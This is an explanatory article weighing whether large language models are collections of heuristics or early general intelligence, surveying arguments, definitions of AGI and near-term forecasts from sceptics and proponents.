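# Are large language models collections of heuristics or early forms of general intelligence? The arguments for and against near-term AGI

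## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who study LLMs disagree about how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Some regard LLMs as large collections of learned rules of thumb that are useful as products but no sign that AGI is close. Others expect systems built on LLMs to match or surpass human experts within a few years. A third group thinks that LLMs lack some essential ideas, and that whoever finds those ideas will build something dangerous.

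The dispute used to be about much longer periods. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in an essay that predicting human-level AI before 2050 was once bold. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance of it by 2036. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence then that AI would become very advanced within, say, thirty years. Sceptics now often argue about the next seven or ten. This shift may be confined to people who follow AI closely. One reader of the essay replied that a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs.

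### How developers make and use a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network text from websites, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever lowers the error, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it learned.

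A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Since about 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem. A program checks each answer against the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. A successful attempt need not resemble anything a person wrote, so this training can go beyond imitation. But it needs automatic marking, which is easy to arrange for a proof or a program but hard for a negotiation or a choice of research topic.

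This training also encourages the model to reason in writing before it answers. Each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

An agent is a model run inside other software, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so anything it works out during one task is lost afterwards unless the harness saves it as notes.

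A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The columnist Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), considers the lower score closer to the ability of a single model and the higher one the ability of a specially tuned system. Both results are real, and people who disagree about what the model can do are sometimes disagreeing about which result to count.

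As of December 2026, the strongest systems can do things that almost no person can, yet they still fail at some ordinary office work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that imitates office workflows. Wu concludes that such models excel at tasks with clear rules and checkable answers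 but often fail at long tasks with vague goals. Training that depends on automatic grading would tend to produce that pattern.

### Heuristics, procedures and world models

A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a good answer for a limited range of inputs. For example, a traveller getting off a train at an unfamiliar station might follow the crowd to find the exit. This usually works, but it fails when the crowd is changing trains.

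A general procedure gives the right answer for every case of a certain kind. Adding numbers in columns and carrying the tens, for example, works for two numbers of any length, even if nobody has added them before.

A world model is an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes. For example, someone who has lived in a town for years has a mental map of it, so when a street closes they can plan a detour they have never walked.

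A collection of heuristics and a general method can be hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone. For example, a model could add 47 and 38 using one rule of thumb that puts the sum in the eighties and another that gives a last digit of 5 because 7 + 8 ends in 5. Together they yield 85 without any carrying. Researchers call this kind of mechanism a bag of heuristics. Each of its many rules makes some answers more likely, and their combined effect determines the output. On familiar sums, its answers look exactly like those of column addition, but on two forty-digit numbers the rule about rough size is too coarse to help, and the answer is wrong. To find out which mechanism a model uses, researchers must either look inside it or give it problems unlike those in its training. The difference is also one of degree, since a large enough bag of heuristics covers a great many cases, and people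 use rules of thumb too.

### Three claims that come apart

Sceptics often conflate three claims. The mechanism claim is that language models work by heuristics. The use claim is that their value is as useful products, such as a better search engine or a coding tool. The forecast claim is that AGI is not near. Inferring the second claim from the first, or the third from the second, requires a further premise, and some people accept one claim but reject the next.

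François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, has long argued that language models rely on memorised patterns and fail on problems far from their training data, a view close to the mechanism claim. Yet in 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, because he expects another method, program synthesis (automatic search for a program that solves the problem), to supply what the models lack. To conclude from the mechanism claim that AGI is not near, one must also assume that nobody will soon find what is missing and that a larger collection of heuristics would not be enough without it.

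The forum writer TsviBT accepts the forecast claim based on a different view of the mechanism. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he says language models have "fixed, partial concepts", which they can combine in new ways and use for new deductions within some range. This is more than a bag of heuristics, but he thinks the models lack the human ability to remake a concept when a new context requires it.

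The claims about mechanism and the forecasts also don't settle how much the models are worth commercially. TsviBT thinks that language models "should already be able to make a lot of money". *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, agrees that AGI is far off and describes current AI as a set of frozen skills. But it predicts that the valuations of AI companies will have to crash, and it calls ChatGPT "a fantastic search engine, but a miserable thinker".

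Even if models are merely good tools for programmers and researchers, they may speed up the work that leads to AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their short forecasts mainly on an estimate that this is already happening at Anthropic. Someone could find that argument persuasive while denying that today's models are generally intelligent.

### What counts as AGI

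A second difficulty with the forecast claim is that writers mean different things by AGI. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Toner prefers "human-level AI" because it sounds vague and prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the world to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, whose benchmark had supplied the most striking evidence, said it did not claim the model was AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a score of 41.4% on office workflows is hard to reconcile with that definition. Google DeepMind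 instead treats AGI as a matter of degree, with five levels of performance and generality and ten cognitive abilities to measure.

Some definitions concern how a system learns. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* counts a system as generally intelligent only if it can learn new things quickly from little new experience. The essay's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. A human professional needs at most 23 years, even assuming sixteen hours of play a day from birth to age 35, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. By this standard, AlphaStar's skill is weak evidence of general intelligence, because human opponents could study its habits and adapt while it could not. A system with many skills, each learned slowly, would not qualify as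 AGI either.

TsviBT's definition covers a system that can eventually affect the world by the route humanity took: "you figure out how to figure stuff out", use those methods to figure out much more, and become able to build powerful things. When a reader pressed for signs that could be checked, he gave three: inventing, unaided, many mathematical concepts as interesting as those human mathematicians invent; doing insightful science unaided; and matching current language models with 1/300 of the training data. He warned that someone could pass the data test with a trick, such as copying from an existing model, that has no bearing on his point.

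The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, defines some milestones by what a company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is higher still and beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. None of these definitions refers to how the AI learns or how it works internally.

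| Bar | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Learns quickly from little data | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 (*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, November 2025) |
| Figures out how to figure things out | Even odds by about 2075 (TsviBT, 2023) |
| Automated Coder | Even odds by mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
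| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |

The rows come from different people and different months. The Automated Coder has a later date than the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher because the group's forecasts shortened sharply between the two. The effect of choosing a more demanding milestone is easier to see when one person forecasts several at once. In April 2025 Eli Lifland gave even odds of a superhuman coder by 2030 and added a year to get a date for AGI, as he recounts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Forecasters also disagree about how long the gaps between milestones will be. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did and Top-Expert-Dominating AI later.

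The dates company leaders give also depend on the threshold they use. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares two statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In a 2023 interview, he said that the answer depends on the threshold, and that a model that seems like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Anthropic later described something far more demanding, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which it said could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. The two date ranges overlap, so a reader who remembers only the dates could mistake them for one prediction.

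Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would have to handle new situations about as well as those experts do, and an AI that could replace the best researchers would, by most readings of the phrase, be figuring out how to figure things out. If either arrives in 2027, the long forecasts in the table will have been wrong even under their own definitions.

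### Dates as distributions

A single date is shorthand for a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the years in which a given level of AI might arrive. The probability usually rises to a peak and then declines over many decades, because there is a limit to how soon AGI could come and hardly any limit to how late. The most likely year, or mode, is then earlier than the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive that year. The median falls in 2030, because the probabilities through 2029 total only 45%.

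This distinction caused confusion about the best-known recent forecast. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the first draft began in January 2024, and he pushed it back a year shortly before publication.

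When the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predictions. Some compared its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, which was more than three years after 2027 but about two and a half years after his old median. Other reports used the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of all the simulated outcomes. The website also displayed Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view. The group's timelines had lengthened, but by less than the headlines implied, and by November 2026 they had shortened again.

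As the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, evidence that AGI is further off can make a forecaster less certain of when it will arrive, because the evidence shifts probability into the long tail, where it spreads over more years.

Sceptics also express their forecasts as probabilities, and those who think AGI is not near differ widely. TsviBT gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within roughly ten to fifteen years of 2023 and another 40–45% to the following 45 years or so, with a long tail after that to allow for civilisational collapse and the possibility that AGI is extremely hard to build. He calls the numbers rough guesses and says the first would be lower if he did not allow for errors in his own reasoning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance at under 0.1% by the end of 2032. TsviBT's near-term estimate is at least thirty times as large, though the windows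 differ by a few years. Someone who accepted his estimate would have reason to prepare for AGI this decade or next, even while expecting it not to arrive by then.

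## The case that language models are collections of heuristics and useful products

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, described language models as memorisers on a massive scale that generalise only a little beyond their training examples. An earlier post by Bouchard on the forum that year listed reasons to expect that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. In a footnote to a later 2025 post there, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under 0.02%.

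Forecasts this low depend partly on a demanding definition of AGI. In the October post, AGI must learn from as few examples as people do, make mistakes as rarely, handle unfamiliar situations as well, and come up with new ideas as readily. Bouchard thinks only such a system could automate all human labour or take over the world.

Bouchard thinks test scores are poor evidence of these abilities. A model that has memorised the answers to an IQ test, or to similar questions, can score highly without being able to solve new problems. Benchmark designers also favour tasks that software can mark and that models can partly do, because a test on which every model scores zero can't be used to compare them. One reader pointed out that some designers instead pick tasks because models do badly on them, so low scores on a new test can also mislead.

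### Skill and intelligence

The posts draw on François Chollet, who distinguishes between having a skill and being able to acquire one. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's idea of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without preparation over Marvin Minsky's idea of it as automating tasks people already do. Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

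The distinction matters because even a slow learner can become very skilled with enough practice. Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese, one after six months of lessons and the other after twenty years. To tell who has the greater gift for languages, one would have to ask how much each had practised, or teach them both a new language. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

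Chollet's assessment of current systems has become more favourable. In January 2025, he wrote that a system able to pass the first ARC test had "non-zero fluid intelligence" and was no longer relying purely on memorised skill (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). He added that passing was little indication of how close the system was to human intelligence. The Decoder links the progress to test-time adaptation, a group of methods that let a system adjust to a problem while working on it. Chollet did not think larger pretraining runs were having the same effect, and in the abstract of the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

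By September 2026 he was saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and had moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Sceptics can still use his definition of intelligence, but they can't cite him in support of a distant date for AGI.

### The argument in four premises

Step by step, the argument runs:

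1. A language model's skill consists of narrow rules that fit its training data.
2. Such rules fail on problems that differ from that data.
3. General intelligence means learning new things from few examples.
4. More scale adds rules without changing any of this.

If all four are true, larger language models will gain skills without becoming generally intelligent.

If language models work by narrow rules, researchers who look inside one should find many separate rules and no general procedure connecting them. They have found something like this for arithmetic, but the premise covers everything a model can do, and Bouchard infers the premise mainly from how models behave. Chollet says companies pay large workforces to write training examples that fix particular mistakes. Bouchard calls this large-scale special-casing, which makes a model look more intelligent without making it more general.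 If this explanation is right, such a fix should leave closely related mistakes in place, whereas a fix that improved the model's general method should remove many of them too.

The premise that rules fail on new problems is testable only if someone defines "new" before seeing how models do. Every problem resembles earlier ones in some respects, and if critics call a problem new only after models have failed at it, the premise can't be wrong. Bouchard did make a testable claim, writing in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that language models had generated trillions of tokens without a single correct and novel idea in any academic field.

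A reader of the October post argued that a proof should count as new even if a model found it by combining pieces of 16 million papers. Bouchard replied that in the cases known at the time, the models had only searched the papers and mathematicians had combined the pieces. But he agreed that a model that read the literature and came up with new proofs would have had a novel idea. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and announced in November 2026 is very hard to reconcile with the claim about novel ideas, even allowing for Alpöge's part in it. The proof does not undermine the weaker premise that models fail more often and less predictably on unfamiliar problems. But that premise supports a weaker conclusion, because a system that sometimes handles new problems might do so more often after further training.

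The premise about learning from few examples is partly a definition, so no experiment could refute it. It supports a forecast about jobs or danger only if a slow learner could not do most human work. One reader told Bouchard that AI could automate all labour with less data efficiency than people have. Another argued that a system a hundred times faster and a thousand times cheaper than a person can succeed despite being worse at many things, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. Such a system could, for example, reread every clinical trial ever run and rank the treatments for each disease.

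Bouchard answered that new situations come up all the time, and that an AI that can't understand novel ideas could not do the work of a scientist or a journalist. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* similarly argues that a match of five games in one sitting favours AlphaStar, but a hundred games over a month would favour a human professional, who could adapt.

AlphaStar is an imperfect comparison for a language model, though. It could only play StarCraft, and it could not take notes. A language model's weights are frozen too, but during a task it can learn from earlier steps and from its own notes. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents that tested guesses about the rules of unfamiliar games and saved the confirmed rules in files, without any training on those games. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on such games, the model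 needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

These games are small and have fixed rules and goals, so a sceptic can still argue that notes cannot replace the kind of learning that takes a person months. This is a claim about how much a model can learn without changing its weights, and it does not follow from the weights being frozen.

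The premise about scale holds only if models do not generalise much better as they grow and developers change nothing else that matters in the meantime. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that growth won't be enough, partly because many skills leave hardly any data behind. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and there may be no video of how to use an obscure factory tool. Even when video exists, the essay argues, models cannot learn from it in the way they learn from text.

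Electricity is another obstacle. The essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning again by the same factor as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. By the essay's figures, scaling up by that factor once more would take a trillion data centres.

This calculation assumes that the training method stays the same, but developers keep changing it. In spring 2025 Bouchard noted that successive GPT models had all scored about zero on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that the first models to do better, which were trained to reason, still scored below 5%. Bouchard also said that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI. In 2026 Frieder's agents, which run on an open language model, scored 87%. The early results support the claim that more pretraining did little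 for such puzzles, but the later ones show that other changes helped a great deal and did not require a million data centres.

### Why a good product need not be a precursor to AGI

Bouchard uses ChatGPT every day, mainly as a search engine, and finds its progress impressive for a consumer product but unimpressive as progress towards AGI.

Language models can be both collections of heuristics and useful products, because usefulness and progress towards AGI are judged by different standards. Users care whether this year's version handles more of their requests. If a company adds training examples for a thousand common requests, many users will notice the improvement, even if the model is no better at requests nobody anticipated. Someone looking for a precursor to AGI cares mostly about those unanticipated requests. Bouchard has made the same point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its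 playing strength rose very quickly between 2014 and 2017, but people did not treat its rating as a measure of progress towards AGI, because it measured one narrow skill.

Great economic value would not prove that a system is AGI. Bouchard wrote that an AI that could drive cars, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line, but could not do science, would transform the economy without being AGI.

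A small step in general ability can still have large effects. In a discussion of whether progress between GPT models had slowed, one reader observed that a baby changes more profoundly in becoming a toddler than a college student does in earning a PhD, but the student's change does more to make new research possible. Someone who judges models by how much more general they have become could therefore underestimate what the latest improvement makes possible.

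A model's usefulness is also no evidence that it lacks general intelligence, since a generally intelligent system would be a useful product too. The product claim describes what language models would be good for if the four premises were true, but it isn't a separate reason to believe those premises.

Sceptics also have to decide how useful they think the models are. The October post treats economically valuable work as the best test of a system's intelligence, and Bouchard concluded from disappointing results at companies that language models do badly on it. A sceptic who accepts this test could not dismiss models as merely good products if they came to do a large share of office work.

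### Whether a bag of heuristics could be generally intelligent

The step from "heuristics" to "not general" is the weakest part of the argument, because simple parts can make up a general method. Column addition, for example, needs only a table of sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. It is general because a person can repeat the same steps for each column, however many there are.

Language models can repeat steps in this way when they reason in writing. A commenter on LessWrong cited a mathematical result that even linear predictors, which are much simpler than language models, can carry out any algorithm if they write down intermediate steps and use them as input. The commenter concluded that following an algorithm by writing out its steps may be weaker evidence of intelligence than it seems. But the result also makes it harder to argue that a system can't be general because its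 parts are simple.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 LessWrong post, agrees with the sceptics that language models work through heuristics but rejects the conclusion they draw from this. It defines a heuristic as a simple function that a network learns from its training data. One might make "dog" more likely when there are dog ears and a dog snout, and another might look up "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer of the network contains many heuristics, and later layers use the results of earlier ones. The network handles new inputs by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. On this account, models may well plan and have world models, but both are made up of heuristics.

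The post proposes that learning more heuristics, and how to combine them, is enough to reach and surpass AGI, though it presents this claim less confidently than its account of the mechanism. A later edit suggests dropping the word AGI and instead predicts that neural networks will still run on heuristics for the next ten years, however powerful they become, and could plausibly transform the world. An earlier version, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, argues that if larger models are more powerful because they have more heuristics and combine them in more ways, nobody can yet put a limit on what heuristics can do.

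Both sides think that scale adds rules, but they disagree about how much those rules can achieve together. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs and two thousand form nearly two million, so doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. If even a small fraction of the combinations are useful, a model's abilities could grow faster than its stock of rules. If rules mostly work alone, the sceptics are right that adding more only widens coverage. Like the sceptics, the post predicts that such models will be very good at some things while remaining bad at others.

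It also concedes that the hypothesis has a serious weakness. One can break almost any system down into a large enough bag of heuristics, so the hypothesis is compatible with every prediction about what future systems will do. Sceptics therefore cannot rule out any ability just by calling a language model a bag of heuristics. One commenter suggested limits that would let the hypothesis rule some things out, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information.

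Readers of the post discussed a cipher experiment that shows how hard the label is to apply. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is by far the most common online. A model that had only memorised common cases should decode a shift of 13 best, while one that moved through the alphabet one letter at a time should do better on shorter shifts, which leave less room for error. GPT-4 showed both patterns. One commenter saw the advantage on short shifts as a sign of real, if unreliable, reasoning. The reply was that a chain of heuristics, one turning *a* into *b* and the next *b* into *c*, would produce the same pattern. By the end of the exchange, the two largely agreed about what the model could do and disagreed mainly about what to call it.

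Human minds raise the same difficulty. Another LessWrong commenter asked what they are "but bags of heuristics themselves". If they are, a bag of heuristics can be generally intelligent. Someone replied that human heuristics, such as the instincts for hunting and reproduction, are on a different level from those of AI. That may be true, but the more important difference for the sceptics' argument is how quickly people learn new ones. A driver who moves to a cold country learns within a few days to brake earlier on ice. People and language models could both run on heuristics without being equally good at forming new ones.

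A sceptic could therefore give up the claim that language models work by heuristics, and the case would be only slightly weaker. It would then rest on how efficiently a system learns, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

### What the sceptic has to add

To show that larger language models will not become general, sceptics need a reason to think that the methods a model can build from its rules are limited, even when it writes out its reasoning, runs code and keeps notes. Failures on particular tasks are evidence of such a limit if they persist across generations of models.

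A sceptic of near-term AGI must also argue that researchers won't soon find a way past the limit. Bouchard expects some new approach to replace language models eventually, but thinks it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. A reader responded that in 2018 it would have seemed absurd to predict that an approach known from one or two papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models have since done both. The reader, who also doubts that language models will become AGI, thought a new approach might develop even faster because researchers now have far more computing power and better software.

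Another reader objected that much of this software suits current methods and that a different approach would meet bottlenecks of its own. Bouchard replied that seven years of work on language models had not produced AGI, so the example shows only that a lot can happen in that time. The first reader granted that a new approach might well take longer than seven years. But Bouchard's forecast requires the much stronger claim that it almost certainly will, and the history of language models is a reason to doubt that.

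Uncertainty about when the missing ideas will arrive does not justify such confidence. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* allows that the necessary knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than a hundred years. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year. At 1% a year, the average wait would be a hundred years, and the chance over seven years would be about 7%. For the seven-year chance to be as low as 0.1%, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 7,000, with an average wait of about 7,000 years.

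Bouchard can avoid this result by arguing that the yearly chance is not constant, because turning a new idea into a working system takes many years. Even a breakthrough tomorrow would then come too late for 2032. But the forecast then depends on how long development must take, and on nobody having already had the crucial idea.

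## The case that general intelligence needs ideas language models lack

Bouchard's forecast depends on a new idea taking many years to become a working system. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees that language models will never become AGI. But he thinks whatever replaces them could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 90%, with caveats. TsviBT and the forum writer Thane Ruthenis also have doubts about language models but are alarmed about AGI. All three think today's models lack something that AGI needs, though they describe it differently.

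### The ideas a mind needs

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), TsviBT debated the AI safety researcher Abram Demski in writing. TsviBT understood Demski to put a 60% chance on AGI by 2030 and wanted to know what could justify so much confidence.

TsviBT argues that a strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas on the scale of search or gradient descent (improving a system by many small adjustments that each reduce its error). A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default. Evolution found the ones behind human minds by varying many features of brains over an immense time, with designs surviving according to how well the minds that grew from them coped with a lifetime of experience. TsviBT thinks human researchers have few such ideas and isn't impressed by the ones they have. He concludes that someone who doesn't know how many are missing should spread the probability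 of AGI over many decades.

TsviBT considers language models weak evidence that researchers already have the main ideas needed for general intelligence, partly because a person who knew as much about every science as a language model does could do many things that the models can't. When a person talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can usually infer that the person would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. TsviBT thinks people should have concluded from the models' fluency both that the models are surprisingly general and that fluent text takes less general intelligence than anyone had assumed, but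 that many drew only the first conclusion.

He looks instead for the ability to originate ideas. A child, he says, forms the concept of a chair largely independently and later attaches the word to it, whereas a language model takes the concept from people who wrote about chairs. An originated idea need not be new to the world, since someone who reinvents a known theorem without having seen it has also originated it. But every new idea is by definition originated, so new ideas from a model would count against his view. This makes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude awkward for him. He can reply that a proof may combine existing concepts, whereas his test requires new ones. The distinction is real, but by drawing it he concedes that models can do a good deal of mathematics.

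TsviBT also argues that text can't teach a model how to originate ideas. Mathematicians publish a tidy proof and leave out the false starts, and nobody can observe all the small steps in their own thinking, so the text a model is trained on doesn't show the process of discovery. This is a good argument about pretraining, but it applies less to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own false starts.

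### Whether better training can supply them

Demski agreed that models did badly on new problems and needed far more data than people. He had found them excellent as an interactive textbook on category theory until he asked them to apply the theory in an unfamiliar way. But he doubted that these weaknesses were permanent, because new training methods had already twice raised the limit on what models could learn.

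Pretraining on human text limits a model, at best, to what people can write in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, because recognising one is often easier than writing it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises it again, because a program can confirm an answer that no person has found. ChatGPT brought the ratings method to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI's first reasoning model followed in September 2024. Demski saw no reason to expect the limit to stop rising there. He had first made a cruder argument, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. TsviBT replied that this would be no coincidence if the models were learning from human data, and Demski agreed.

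Demski suggested that the next limit might be everything that follows from what people already know. A model that drew all those conclusions would answer questions better than any expert, and could be dangerous, without originating anything in TsviBT's sense. Demski also thought that models could already originate a little. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. TsviBT replied that the model had only attached a name to pieces it already had.

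Demski changed his mind about the models' need for data when he read about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Entrants matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by adjusting the architecture and going over the data more times. TsviBT replied that models at GPT-2's level are much worse than current ones. The result shows that some of the need for data comes from how developers train models, so that need could shrink. But it doesn't show that a network can gain a child's understanding from as much language as a child gets, and TsviBT's argument is about understanding. Demski added that larger models learn more from the same data, so the present limits might simply reflect size, as a parrot's limits do compared with a person's.

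At an earlier live debate, an audience member had compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, since he had a fix for each weakness TsviBT named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that developers can try as many times as they like. When a training method fails, they lose some time and money and try another, whereas in AI safety the first missed problem may be fatal once AI is superintelligent, so researchers need a solution that covers everything in advance. The chance to retry is a good reason to expect AGI eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it by 2030, because a deadline limits the number of retries. TsviBT doubted that fixing weaknesses one by one leads to AGI at all, since a system could do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

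Demski also argued that AI need not be creative itself if it does the routine work of AI research and leaves people more time for ideas. TsviBT accepted that this would help, but doubted it would speed up the research that matters by much more than a factor of two. He said that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind and a lucky one has only one, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas. He gave less than a 4% chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030.

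Neither had a measurement they could use to choose between 4% and 60%. Demski admitted that his estimate depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after conversations with TsviBT and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo.

### Why imitating a learner does not produce one

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the human brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His evidence is that people went from living on the savannah to inventing farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. That design also has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. People operating a new kind of robot by remote control get better at it within hours, without being redesigned first, and Byrnes expects AGI to learn in the same way. He thinks companies are using huge amounts of computing power and engineering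 to work around the lack of this ability in language models.

Byrnes describes part of what he thinks language models lack in a March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He uses "continual learning" to mean learning that permanently changes a system's weights and builds on what the system learned earlier. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, went from random play to superhuman skill this way. People also learn continually, and Byrnes says that no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old do the work of the expert they could become after twenty years in a field.

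To explain why imitation can't produce this ability, he imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million rounds. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, watches the program and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. It may reproduce the skill it saw, but to keep improving as the program would, it must calculate, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the original's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can represent only what fits into a fixed sequence of calculations. The only practical way to get the result of a million learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is learning rather than imitating.

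One reader thought Byrnes had identified the wrong cause. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and with *D* layers it can carry out at most about *D* successive learning steps while producing one token, however it was trained. This strengthens the argument for a single token, but a language model produces thousands of tokens, and each can build on those before it.

Byrnes doesn't think this helps much. He imagines giving a textbook on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, to a language model that has never seen anything about the subject, then asking it questions that go beyond the book. He predicts that it would fail however long it reasoned. Each sentence in the book explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of others, and a student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. A human student learns along the way, so a page that meant nothing in the first week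 may make sense in the fourth. The model's weights stay the same, so the textbook and its own notes remain as unfamiliar as they were at the start.

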